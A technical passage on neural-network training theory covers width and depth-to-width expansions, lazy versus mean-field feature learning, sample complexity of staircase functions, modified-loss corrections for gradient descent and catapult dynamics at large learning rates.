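$$\lambda_\infty = \lambda_0\sqrt{1+q}, \qquad q=\frac{4y^2}{n\lambda_0^2}.$$

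With $n=1{,}000$, $y=1$ and the usual starting weights, $q$ is 0.001 and the kernel grows by only 0.05%, which the first correction describes almost perfectly. If all the starting weights are ten times smaller, with $n$ and $y$ unchanged, the initial kernel shrinks by a factor of 100 and $q$ rises to 10. The kernel then grows by a factor of 3.3, but expanding the square root in powers of $1/n$ gives factors of 6 at first order, $-6.5$ at second and 56 at third.

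With even smaller starting weights, $\lambda$ soon becomes approximately $2f/\sqrt n$, and the output obeys

$$\frac{df}{dt}\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,f\,(y-f).$$

This is the logistic equation again, with its long plateau and comparatively fast rise. The frozen kernel instead predicts a steady exponential approach to the target. No exponentially small term appears here. The $1/n$ series for the final kernel has nonzero coefficients at every order, but it converges only when $q$ is below 1. A Padé approximant built from its first three coefficients gives 2.4 at $q=10$, much closer to the true 3.3 than any of the partial sums.

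A large number of training examples can have the same effect as small weights. Suppose there are $P$ orthogonal inputs of length 1, each with a target of $+1$ or $-1$. If the starting weights are also suitably orthogonal, the same equations describe the part of the output that training must build up, with $y^2$ replaced by $P$. For weights of the usual size, $q = P/n$. At $n=1{,}000$ and $P=500$, the kernel grows by 22% along the learned direction, and the $1/n$ correction is no longer small. This is a simple case of Ringel and colleagues' warning that the number of examples must stay well below the width.

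### How long the truncation stays accurate

Huang and Yau proved how accurate the truncated hierarchy is during training. Suppose one keeps the tensors up to $O_p$, with $p$ even, and holds $O_p$ at its initial value. Setting $p=2$ gives the frozen kernel and $p=4$ the first correction. If the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is at least $\lambda$, the proof covers times up to

$$t \le \min\left\{\frac{c\sqrt{\lambda n/P}}{(\ln n)^{C}},\ \frac{n^{\,p/(2(p+1))}}{(\ln n)^{C'}}\right\},$$

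where $c$, $C$ and $C'$ are constants. Up to that time, the combined error in the outputs on the training set is at most a constant times

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}\sqrt P}{n^{p/2}}\,\min\{t,\,P/\lambda\}.$$

The proof assumes a fixed depth and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also requires any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent.

At any fixed time, the error vanishes as $n$ grows, and keeping more tensors makes it vanish faster. But the time limit improves only slowly. Its second part grows as $n^{1/3}$ for the frozen kernel and $n^{2/5}$ for the first correction, and never faster than $\sqrt n$ however many tensors one keeps. At a width of 1,000, ignoring logarithms and constants, these rates give times of 10, 16 and at most 32.

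The $\sqrt n$ arises because the kernel's rate of change can itself grow with time. Huang and Yau bound this rate by roughly $(1+t)/n$, which allows a total change of about $t^2/n$, so by $t\approx\sqrt n$ the kernel may have changed by an amount of order 1. Keeping two more tensors also multiplies the error bound by about $t^2/n$. At $n=10{,}000$, this factor is 1/100 at time 10, but at time 200 it would be 4, so adding orders would increase the error bound.

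Dyer and Gur-Ari derive their result on the kernel in a way that makes this problem hard to see. They show that every time derivative of the average kernel at the start of training is of order $1/n$, and conclude that the kernel changes by order $1/n$ up to any fixed time. This conclusion assumes that one can exchange the sum of the Taylor series in time with the large-width limit. If the $k$-th derivative at the start were $a^k/n$, for example, the total change by time $t$ would be $(e^{at}-1)/n$. For $a=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the change reaches 1 at $t \approx 6.9$, even though each of those derivatives is only 1/1,000.

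Fitting the data takes about $P/\lambda$ time, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For the proof to cover all of training, the width must be much larger than $(P/\lambda)^3$. With 1,000 examples and $\lambda=1$, that means more than a billion neurons per layer. This bound is a worst case, though, and real networks may follow the truncated equations for much longer.

Every equation in the hierarchy has the training errors $r_\alpha$ as a factor. If the network fits its data quickly, these errors shrink exponentially, and all the tensors stop changing before small inaccuracies can accumulate. On a plateau the errors stay large, so each tensor keeps changing the one before it and the inaccuracies can build up. The proof therefore no longer applies when a plateau precedes a sudden drop in error, and this is also where the expansion is most likely to fail.

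### Depth and the ratio of depth to width

Random ReLU layers show why successive terms of the width expansion scale as $L/n$ and not just as $1/n$. With weights of variance $2/n$, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor

$$M=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i Z_i^2,$$

where $Z_i$ is a standard Gaussian and $\xi_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because a ReLU blocks half of the signals on average. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (2021) gives the variance behind the result. The factor has mean 1 and variance $5/n$, so its average square is $1+5/n$. The factors of different layers are independent. After $L$ layers, the average square of the squared length, relative to the square of its mean, is therefore

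$$\left(1+\frac5n\right)^L = 1+\frac{5L}{n}+\frac{25L(L-1)}{2n^2}+\dots$$

The small fluctuations from each layer multiply. If $L$ and $n$ both grow while $L/n$ stays fixed, the expression tends to $e^{5L/n}$. This joint limit sums the leading powers of $L/n$ from every order of the width expansion.

| $L/n$ | Joint limit | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.051 | 1.050 | 1.051 |
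| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 148 | 6 | 18.5 |

At $L/n=1$, even ten orders leave an error of about 1.4%. But the series for $e^{5L/n}$ converges at every value of $L/n$, so perturbation theory can capture this behavior with enough terms. The first-order result is a poor approximation for deep, narrow networks.

The joint limit also gives the whole distribution of outputs. The logarithm of the squared length is a sum of many small independent terms, so it becomes Gaussian. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) proves that the output at a given input tends to a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one (a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian). The log-normal variable's logarithm has mean $-\tfrac{5}{4}L/n$ and variance $\tfrac{5}{4}L/n$. At $L/n=1$, the squared length still averages 1, but its median is only about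 0.08. A few networks with very large signals keep the average up, so it is a poor guide to a typical network.

When the layers have different widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, the sum $1/n_1+\dots+1/n_L$ replaces $L/n$. *How to Start Training* (2018) shows that fluctuations in squared length from layer to layer grow exponentially with this sum. One layer of 50 neurons contributes as much to the sum as 20 layers of 1,000. Jefferson (2025) finds the same depth-to-width ratio in *NN/QFT correspondence*, using a separate field-theory construction that also covers recurrent networks, which reuse the same layer over time.

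Bahri and colleagues report that the change in the kernel after one step of gradient descent scales as $L/n$, the ratio of depth to width. A larger ratio therefore means more feature learning, but when it is too large, different random starts produce very different networks. Roberts and Yaida estimate the ratio that best balances these effects, and find that residual connections, which let signals skip layers, increase this optimal ratio.

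### Does a small ratio make a trained network predictable?

Yaida and Roberts defended this theory in the comments on jylin04's summary of their book on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. A commenter objected that the theory describes networks with a poor choice of scaling. Under that scaling, a wider network learns fewer features, while other scalings let even an infinitely wide network learn them. In the critic's view, a network near the frozen-kernel limit is predictable only to the extent that it has lost its ability to learn.

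Yaida and Roberts replied that many practical networks, from simple ones to the language model GPT-3, perform well at ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. The first-order theory should therefore be fairly accurate, with a known error of order $(L/n)^2$. They agreed that lowering the ratio reduces feature learning, but pointed out that raising it also increases the differences between random starts. They added that a network in the standard scaling can learn features even at infinite width if its depth grows with its width.

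The figures above support using these expansions for simple averages over untrained networks. For random ReLU layers, the first-order result is 9% too low at $L/n=0.1$, and the error is about 0.1% at $L/n=0.01$. But the size of an error of order $(L/n)^2$ also depends on its coefficient, which varies with the quantity being predicted. The average fourth power of the squared length, which depends more on rare networks, is $e^{30L/n}$ in the joint limit. At $L/n=0.1$ this is about 20, but the first-order estimate is 4.

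The claim is weaker for trained networks. In the exactly solved example with 1,000 neurons and one hidden layer, $L/n$ is only 0.001, yet the kernel grows by 22% with 500 examples. With one example and starting weights ten times smaller than usual, it grows by a factor of 3.3. The second case lies outside the standard initialisation that Yaida and Roberts have in mind, but the first uses weights of the usual size and has fewer examples than neurons. Huang and Yau's bound also depends on the training time, the number of examples and the smallest eigenvalue. A small $L/n$ therefore does not guarantee a small error after training.

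Within this expansion, the theory's predictions become less accurate as the network's features change more. The first correction to the kernel scales as $L/n$ and the error as $(L/n)^2$, so reducing $L/n$ makes the theory more accurate but also brings the network closer to one with frozen features. Practical networks seem to benefit from changing their features. Huang and Yau cite a measured performance gap of 5% to 6% between convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and the corresponding frozen kernels, and suggest that changes in the kernel explain it. That gap is modest and does not by itself show that a first-order correction would be inadequate.

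Leaving the limit is not enough to ensure more learning. At $L/n=1$, the median squared length is 0.08, so most untrained ReLU networks pass on much weaker signals than the average suggests. This supports Yaida and Roberts's warning about random starts. They are also right about the joint limit, where infinite width does not by itself prevent feature learning. But at a fixed ratio of 0.01, the first-order change in the kernel is still small unless the data or the length of training amplifies it.

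*Renormalization Redux*, a later post that favours using field theory to interpret networks, expresses the hope that some practical networks have a small enough ratio for these methods. But in the discussion below the post, one of its two authors says that neither of them thinks AI in general is in this nearly Gaussian regime, because models in that regime capture only correlations in the data. In the same comment, the author calls it an accident that Gaussian methods can learn MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If so, success on MNIST is weak evidence that the expansion will work on harder tasks.

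Yaida and Roberts point out that in the scaling the critic prefers, neurons interact strongly even at infinite width. Their closed formula for the trained network requires weak interactions, so it does not apply there.

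## Infinite-width limits in which features are learned

The scaling that Yaida and Roberts's critic prefers differs from the standard one mainly in the factor in front of the output layer. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\alpha(n)\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x),$$

in which every weight starts with a typical size of 1. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, this is the network whose kernel freezes as the width grows. With $\alpha=1/n$, its features change during training however wide it is.

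### How the output factor decides the limit

With the factor $1/n$, the output's sensitivity to each weight is of order $1/n$. If the learning rate didn't depend on $n$, each weight would move by about $1/n$, the output would change by about $n\times 1/n\times 1/n = 1/n$, and a very wide network would learn almost nothing. The learning rate therefore has to grow in proportion to $n$, so that each weight moves by an amount of order 1 and the output does too.

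| | Factor $1/\sqrt n$ | Factor $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | order 1 | order $n$ |
| Movement of each weight | $1/\sqrt n$ | order 1 |
| Output before training | order 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Relative change of the kernel | $1/n$ | order 1 |

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the first kind of training "lazy". Researchers often call the second kind "rich". For a squared loss, training is lazy if

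$$\kappa = \|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1, where $f_0$ is the starting output, $y$ stands for the targets, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A small $\kappa$ means that the loss can fall a long way before $Df$, and with it the kernel, changes noticeably. For the two-layer network, Chizat and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is on average at most of order $1/\sqrt n + 1/(n\alpha(n))$. Training becomes lazy whenever $n\alpha(n)$ grows without limit, and $\alpha=1/n$ is the borderline case in which the bound stops shrinking.

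Large width is not essential to this argument, because almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Simon and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with 200 hidden neurons, two-dimensional inputs and a target made of three neurons. With $\alpha=0.1/n$, the weights grew and clustered around the three target directions, while with $\alpha=30/n$ they barely moved, although the loss still fell. When Chizat and colleagues made image-recognition networks lazy, performance dropped to a level that some classical linear methods could match. One explanation of grokking is that training moves late from lazy to rich.

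### A plateau in the leading term

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) sets $\alpha=1/(\gamma_0 n)$ and the learning rate to $\gamma_0^2 n$. Training is lazy when $\gamma_0$ is zero and richer at larger values. At infinite width, the exactly solvable linear network with one training example that Bahri and colleagues discuss obeys the same two equations as before, but with $\gamma_0^2$ in place of $1/n$. The kernel's growth disappears as the network widens under the standard scaling, but it persists at infinite width under this one. The kernel ends up $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2y^2}$ times its initial size, which is 41% larger for $\gamma_0=y=1$.

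One can still expand in $\gamma_0$ around lazy training, but the series converges only while $\gamma_0|y|$ is below 1. The $1/n$ series for this network also has a limited range.

For large $\gamma_0$, the output follows the logistic curve, staying near zero for a long time and then rising quickly. If $\gamma_0y=1{,}000$ and the unit of time is $1/(2\gamma_0y)$, the output reaches 10% of its target after 5.4 units and 90% after 9.8. The first 10% takes more than half of the time needed to reach 90%, compared with less than 5% when the kernel is frozen. The sudden drop in the loss is therefore part of the infinite-width solution in this scaling, without any corrections in $1/n$. An expansion around the frozen kernel cannot reproduce the drop because $\gamma_0y$ is far outside the range where the series converges.

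### Each neuron in an average field

With a nonlinear activation function, the equations no longer reduce to two numbers, but another simplification takes over. For the factor $1/n$, with the learning rate scaled to match, gradient flow moves the input weights of neuron $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\frac1P\sum_{\alpha=1}^P r_\alpha\,v_i\,\sigma'(u_i\cdot x_\alpha)\,x_\alpha,$$

where $r_\alpha$ is again the error on example $\alpha$. The other neurons appear in this equation only through the errors. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) compares the neurons to particles that interact only through a field to which all contribute about equally. In this case, the field is the function that the whole network computes.

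Each neuron contributes only $1/n$ of that function, so in a very wide network we can treat the field as given when working out how a single neuron moves. If we guess how the errors will change over time, the equation determines a neuron's path from any starting weights. Averaging over all starting weights then gives the network's output. The equation is called self-consistent because the errors in this output must match the guess. In the limit, a differential equation for the distribution of neurons replaces the $n$ separate equations. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) is one of the papers that introduced this mean-field limit, and its results imply that the loss landscape stays essentially the same as $n$ grows, provided $n$ is much larger than $d$.

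Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren tested self-consistency directly in their series of posts, *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two variables, and the weights of its neurons formed a clover-leaf pattern. They then held that network's output fixed as a background and trained 2,048 single neurons against it independently. Together, these neurons reproduced the clover leaf and reached a very similar loss. When the background was wrong, the neurons did not match it.

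A self-consistent equation can have several solutions. Rubin and colleagues use this to explain a switch from memorising to generalising in networks trained on modular addition. So the leading term in this limit can contain competing states as well as plateaus.

### Deep networks and finite width

In a deep network, a neuron in a middle layer receives signals from $n$ neurons that are also changing, which makes the right scaling harder to find. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered a family of scalings in which the multipliers, starting weights and learning rate all vary as powers of $n$. They proved that if training neither blows up nor leaves the output unchanged, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as $n$ grows. Within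 this family, no infinite-width limit has a kernel that changes only slightly, so the truncated tensor hierarchy describes finite networks, not an infinite-width limit.

Yang and Hu also found the scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up, which they called the maximal update parametrisation. Output weights start at a typical size of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The learning rate is proportional to $n$ for the first layer, constant for the middle layers and proportional to $1/n$ for the last one. With one hidden layer, this is the mean-field limit. In a test on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text, the infinitely wide feature-learning network outperformed both the frozen kernel and finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

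Bordelon and Pehlevan reached the same limit by a different method, dynamical mean-field theory. Their average field consists of kernels that measure, for each layer, how similar its activities and gradients are between any two examples at any two times. One uses these kernels to simulate typical neurons, averages over those neurons to get new kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. In networks with three hidden layers trained on ten images, the measured kernels began to match the predicted ones almost perfectly at a width of about 500.

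They also compared the theory with simpler approximations, on a linear network with five hidden layers, a width of 1,000, $\gamma_0=1$ and 100 examples. Neither the frozen kernel nor the frozen kernel with its leading correction followed the true loss curve. A third approximation treats the weights that carry signals forward as independent of the weights that carry gradients backward, although they are the same weights. It works early in training or near $\gamma_0=0$, but it also failed here. Only the full theory remained accurate over a wide range of $\gamma_0$.

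One can also expand in $1/n$ around the mean-field limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, write the probability of a set of kernels and outputs $q$ as proportional to $e^{nS(q)}$ and expand around the point where this probability peaks. The corrections are small in $1/n$ even if the features change a lot, and in two-layer networks richer training brings the network closer to its infinite-width limit. The first correction describes simple tasks well, but higher-order ones seem to matter with large training sets or more realistic tasks. In convolutional networks trained on small colour images, finite width changed the speed of training significantly, even after averaging over many networks. If $S$ has a second peak, a series around the first does not capture it, as in the two-state example.

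### How much data a frozen kernel needs

The difference between the two limits also shows up in the amount of data they need. Suppose each input is a random list of $d$ signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the target depends on only three of them, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, whose positions are unknown. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two such targets:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

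The first function is a parity and the second is a staircase. Any method with fixed features, including the frozen kernel, needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either one.

A counting argument explains this for the parity. A kernel method trained on $P$ examples can only combine $P$ functions, one per example, and these functions do not depend on the labels. There are 161,700 ways to choose three signs from $d=100$, and the corresponding products are uncorrelated with one another. Any $P$ functions can therefore account for at most a fraction $P/161{,}700$ of the variance of such a product, averaged over all choices. With 10,000 examples, that is about 6%.

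A two-layer network in the mean-field limit can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to $d$. In the staircase, the term $z_1$ immediately increases a neuron's weight on $z_1$. Once that weight has grown, the term $z_1z_2$ changes the weight on $z_2$, and then $z_1z_2z_3$ changes the weight on $z_3$. With the parity, the initial gradient for each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two. All three weights start near zero, so training starts close to a saddle.

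In general, Abbe and colleagues prove that the network can learn the target from order $d$ examples in a single pass only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. They also prove that this condition is sufficient, apart from rare degenerate cases. If the staircase gets longer slowly enough as $d$ grows, the network still needs only a polynomial number of examples, while fixed-feature methods need a number that grows faster than any polynomial.

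### Can higher-order terms close the gap?

Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, expanded a network in powers of how far its weights move. The linear term gives the frozen kernel and normally dominates in wide networks, but they suppressed it by multiplying each neuron's movement by a random sign. With a prefactor of $1/\sqrt n$ and movements of size $n^{-1/4}$, the linear contributions mostly cancel and add up to about $n^{-1/4}$. The quadratic contributions don't cancel, because the signs square to 1, so they add up to order 1 and become the leading term.

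For the target $x_1x_2$ with noisy labels, the frozen kernel needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, whereas Bai and Lee's quadratic network needs about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For polynomials of degree $k$ or higher, a network dominated by its $k$-th-order term can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of up to $d^{k-1}$. These gains require inputs spread almost evenly in all directions, a very wide network and a modified loss that averages over the random signs. Most of the comparisons, though not the one for $x_1x_2$, are between upper bounds, so the true differences could be smaller.

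Dmitry and Lauren argue that correction terms work only where the Gaussian-process description (the frozen-kernel picture or something close to it) already performs well. They also argue that corrections cannot remove this description's need for exponentially many examples on some targets that ordinary training learns easily. The first claim holds for a controlled expansion in $1/n$. If the kernel's predictions are wrong by an amount of order 1, any correction large enough to fix them is so large that the neglected terms may matter too. The failure of the leading correction in the five-layer linear network is consistent with this.

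The lower bounds of Abbe and colleagues do not prove the claim, however. They apply to features fixed independently of the labels, whereas the first correction to the kernel depends on the labels. They also establish a superpolynomial rather than exponential gap for growing staircases, and the gap is only polynomial for a staircase of fixed length.

In Bai and Lee's result, higher-order terms can help a great deal where the kernel does badly, but only because the random signs stop them from being small corrections. Even then, a saving of $d^{k-1}$ at a fixed order $k$ would not make a superpolynomial requirement polynomial, so the order would have to keep rising as the staircase gets longer.

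### The cost of a better starting point

The mean-field limit usually gives coupled equations that theorists have to solve numerically, instead of a closed formula like Roberts and Yaida's. For $P$ examples and $T$ training steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan's method uses matrices of size $PT\times PT$ and takes time proportional to $P^3T^3$. Training a network of width $n$ takes time proportional to about $PTn^2$. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 steps and a width of 1,000, these scalings give $10^{18}$ for the theory and $10^{12}$ for the network, so training the network takes far less computation than solving the equations that describe it.

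The equations are easier to solve for deep linear networks, where they become algebraic. In the nonlinear case, Bordelon and Pehlevan say that their derivation is not entirely rigorous, and it assumes that $P$ and $T$ stay fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu's limit is rigorous, but computing it exactly takes exponential time. Even for two layers, the distribution of neurons is defined over a space with more than $d$ dimensions, which is manageable only if the problem has special structure. Dmitry and Lauren expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow models, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones.

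### When width grows with the input dimension

In all of these limits the width goes to infinity first, but practical networks often have widths comparable to their input dimension. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) covers the case where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. A two-layer student network learns to imitate a two-layer teacher of the same width from random Gaussian inputs, using a fresh example at every step.

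The natural quantities to track are the overlaps between student and teacher neurons, but there are $n^2$ of them. Early in training, the overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution, and two order parameters are enough to describe learning. They measure how well the student has captured the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, respectively. The student learns the linear part after about $d/\eta$ steps and the quadratic part after about $d^2/\eta$ steps. Except in special cases such as a quadratic activation function, the loss then plateaus at the level a kernel method can reach with on the order of $d^2$ examples.

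The loss falls further only when individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, which Zhou and colleagues call specialisation. While an overlap $\omega$ is small, it grows roughly as $d\omega/dt\propto\omega^{r-1}$. Here $r$ is the lowest degree above two that appears when one writes the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. For ReLU, $r$ is 4, and an overlap that starts small spends three quarters of the wait merely doubling. This accounts for the long plateau and the comparatively sudden end. At a fixed learning rate, the predicted time until specialisation grows as

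$$\frac{n^{1+r/2}}{(\ln n)^{(r-2)/2}},$$

and simulations with widths up to 560 followed this prediction closely. The full estimate also takes account of the noise from using one example at a time. That noise forces the learning rate down as the network grows, and the time becomes proportional to $n^r/(\ln n)^{r-2}$. Having already learned the quadratic part helps, because it keeps the noise from accumulating. For ReLU, this could allow a learning rate about 75 times higher.

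This theory predicts when specialisation begins, but the two order parameters no longer describe training after that point. In the limit, the equations for all the overlaps still contain the transition, but the theory lacks a short description of it. Zhou and colleagues found five quantities that reproduce training if every student neuron starts slightly aligned with its own teacher neuron, but that starting point skips the transition. The theory also assumes that the early overlaps are Gaussian, which simulations support but no one has yet proved. The predicted times depend on using each example only once, since earlier work found that reusing examples lets a network learn some directions that are hard to find in a single pass.

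## Expansions in the learning rate

Gradient descent differs from gradient flow by corrections in powers of the learning rate $\eta$. The first correction is simple and works well where the loss has low curvature. But networks often train at learning rates too large for the series to converge.

### Gradient flow on a modified loss

Suppose gradient flow runs for a time $\eta$, which corresponds to one step of gradient descent. The gradient changes along the way, so to second order in $\eta$ the flow ends at

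$$\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla\mathcal L,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent ends at $\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L$. Adding $-\frac{\eta}{2}H\nabla\mathcal L$ to the flow's velocity cancels the difference. Since $H\nabla\mathcal L$ is half the gradient of $|\nabla\mathcal L|^2$, the corrected flow is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\Big(\mathcal L+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla\mathcal L|^2\Big).$$

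To first order in the learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent behaves like gradient flow on a loss with an added penalty that grows with the loss's steepness. Barrett and Dherin derived this modified loss in 2021, and others have since added higher-order penalties. For a smooth loss and a fixed training time, including the first penalty reduces the error of the gradient flow approximation from order $\eta$ to order $\eta^2$.

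A loss with constant curvature shows where the series stops working. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. A flow with decay rate $r$ multiplies it by $e^{-r\eta}$ in the same time, so the two agree if

$$r = -\frac{\ln(1-\eta\lambda)}{\eta} = \lambda+\frac{\eta\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\eta^2\lambda^3}{3}+\dots$$

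The first two terms match those from the modified loss. The series converges only for $\eta\lambda$ below 1. At exactly 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step, which no finite decay rate can reproduce. Between 1 and 2, it jumps across the minimum at every step but gets closer each time. Above 2, each jump lands further away and the weight diverges.

| $\eta\lambda$ | Exact factor per step | Plain flow | Modified loss | One more term |
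|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 3 | −2.000 | 0.050 | 0.0006 | 0.00000007 |

At $\eta\lambda=1.5$ the flow follows the wrong path but still reaches the minimum. At $\eta\lambda=3$ the weight doubles in size at every step, while the flow predicts fast convergence, and each further correction makes the predicted convergence faster.

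Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested the modified loss on a convolutional network trained with $\eta=0.01$. While the largest curvature stayed below $2/\eta$, plain gradient flow tracked gradient descent accurately, and the modified flow tracked it more closely still. Once the curvature reached $2/\eta$, both flows departed from gradient descent's path. Most of the total discrepancy arose then, so the first correction removes only a small part of the error.

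In some earlier experiments, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss improved performance on new data, which suggested that the penalty had a larger role. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped indirectly, by leading the network to a flatter region. Gradient descent on the penalised loss becomes unstable at a lower curvature, and in their example curvature settled at 78 instead of 200.

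### The catapult

A network can survive a learning rate that would make a constant-curvature loss diverge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how with the exactly solvable linear network from the width expansion, $f=v\cdot u/\sqrt n$. With a target of 0 for its single training example, one step of gradient descent changes the weights to

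$$u-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad v-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u.$$

Multiplying these out, with the kernel $\lambda=(|u|^2+|v|^2)/n$, gives

$$f \to f\Big(1-\eta\lambda+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \lambda\to\lambda+\frac{\eta f^2}{n}(\eta\lambda-4).$$

These updates are exact. When the network fits its example, $\lambda$ is also the largest curvature of the loss.

If $\eta\lambda$ starts below 2 in a wide network, the output $f$ shrinks and $\lambda$ barely changes. If $\eta\lambda$ starts between 2 and 4, the output grows at first, but $\lambda$ then falls by an amount proportional to $f^2$ until $\eta\lambda$ is below 2 and the output can shrink to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because training leaves a sharply curved region and settles in a flatter one. If $\eta\lambda$ starts above 4, the growing output increases $\lambda$ as well,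 and training diverges.

The table follows a network of width 10,000 that starts with $f=1$, $\lambda=2$ and $\eta=1.5$, so that $\eta\lambda=3$.

| Step | $\eta\lambda$ | Exact output | Frozen kernel | With the $1/n$ correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.92 | −30.4 | −32 | −30.4 |
| 6 | 2.70 | 52.2 | 64 | 50.9 |
| 7 | 1.90 | −56.7 | −128 | −23.2 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 10.2 | 256 | −583 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 1,024 | −52,700 |

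The loss climbs from 0.5 to about 1,600 and then collapses, and $\lambda$ ends near 0.15. Under gradient flow on the same network, the loss declines steadily.

The output initially doubles at every step, so $f^2$ quadruples. The terms of formal order $1/n$ therefore become as large as the leading ones when $4^t\approx n$, after about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ steps, or 7 steps for $n=10{,}000$. The $k$-th correction is roughly $(4^t/n)^k$ times the leading term, so all the corrections become important at the same time.

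After $t$ steps, the network's output is a polynomial in $1/n$ of degree $(3^t-1)/2$, so the $1/n$ series is finite at any fixed step. At step 8, for example, keeping all 3,280 orders gives the exact output. But a wider network catapults later, so no fixed number of orders captures the catapult at every width. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (Meltzer and Liu, 2023) calls these dynamics "non-perturbative", which is right for an expansion in $1/n$ that holds the number of steps fixed.

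As with the logistic equation, the remedy is to let the time grow with the delay. Written in terms of $\eta\lambda$ and $b=\eta^2f^2/n$, the two updates no longer contain $n$:

$$b\to b\,(1-\eta\lambda+b)^2,\qquad \eta\lambda\to\eta\lambda+b\,(\eta\lambda-4).$$

Width only sets the starting value of $b$. In this example, quadrupling the width delays the catapult by one step and makes the peak loss four times as high, but changes almost nothing else. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore take a large-width limit in which the number of steps grows as $\ln n$, and the catapult appears in its leading term.

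An expansion in how far the weights move can also capture the catapult. In *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the first two orders of this expansion for a two-layer ReLU network. They proved that, when the network trains on a single example, the loss climbs to at least the order of $n(\eta\lambda-2)^2/\ln n$ before it falls back. The range of learning rates that produce a catapult does not shrink as the network widens, even though a wide network is almost linear within any fixed distance of its starting weights. This is because the weights travel further during a catapult in wider networks, and so leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

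Meltzer and Liu proved that catapults occur in a broader class of two-layer networks without this approximation. In their simplest case, the squared length of the weights shrinks whenever $\eta\lambda$ is below 4, which keeps the loss finite. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since ReLU networks in experiments train successfully up to about $\eta\lambda=12$.

Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the catapult to happen within about the first 100 steps in practical networks, and they often found the best performance at learning rates that cause one. But in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues varied the output factor over many orders of magnitude and saw catapults only where feature learning was weak. With a squared loss, catapults occurred only in a narrow band of learning rates. Where feature learning was strong,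 the loss instead stayed on a plateau and then dropped.

### Large learning rates in wide networks

Practitioners usually train networks with the standard scaling, which has no extra factor in front of the output. After one step at learning rate $\eta$ in a network of width $n$, the change in the output weights alone moves the output by about $\eta n$ times the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The learning rate must therefore be of order $1/n$ to keep the output finite as $n$ grows, and at that rate an infinitely wide network learns no features. But the best learning rates in practice fall more slowly, often roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. At a width of 10,000, that is 100 times larger than the $1/n$ limit, ignoring constants.

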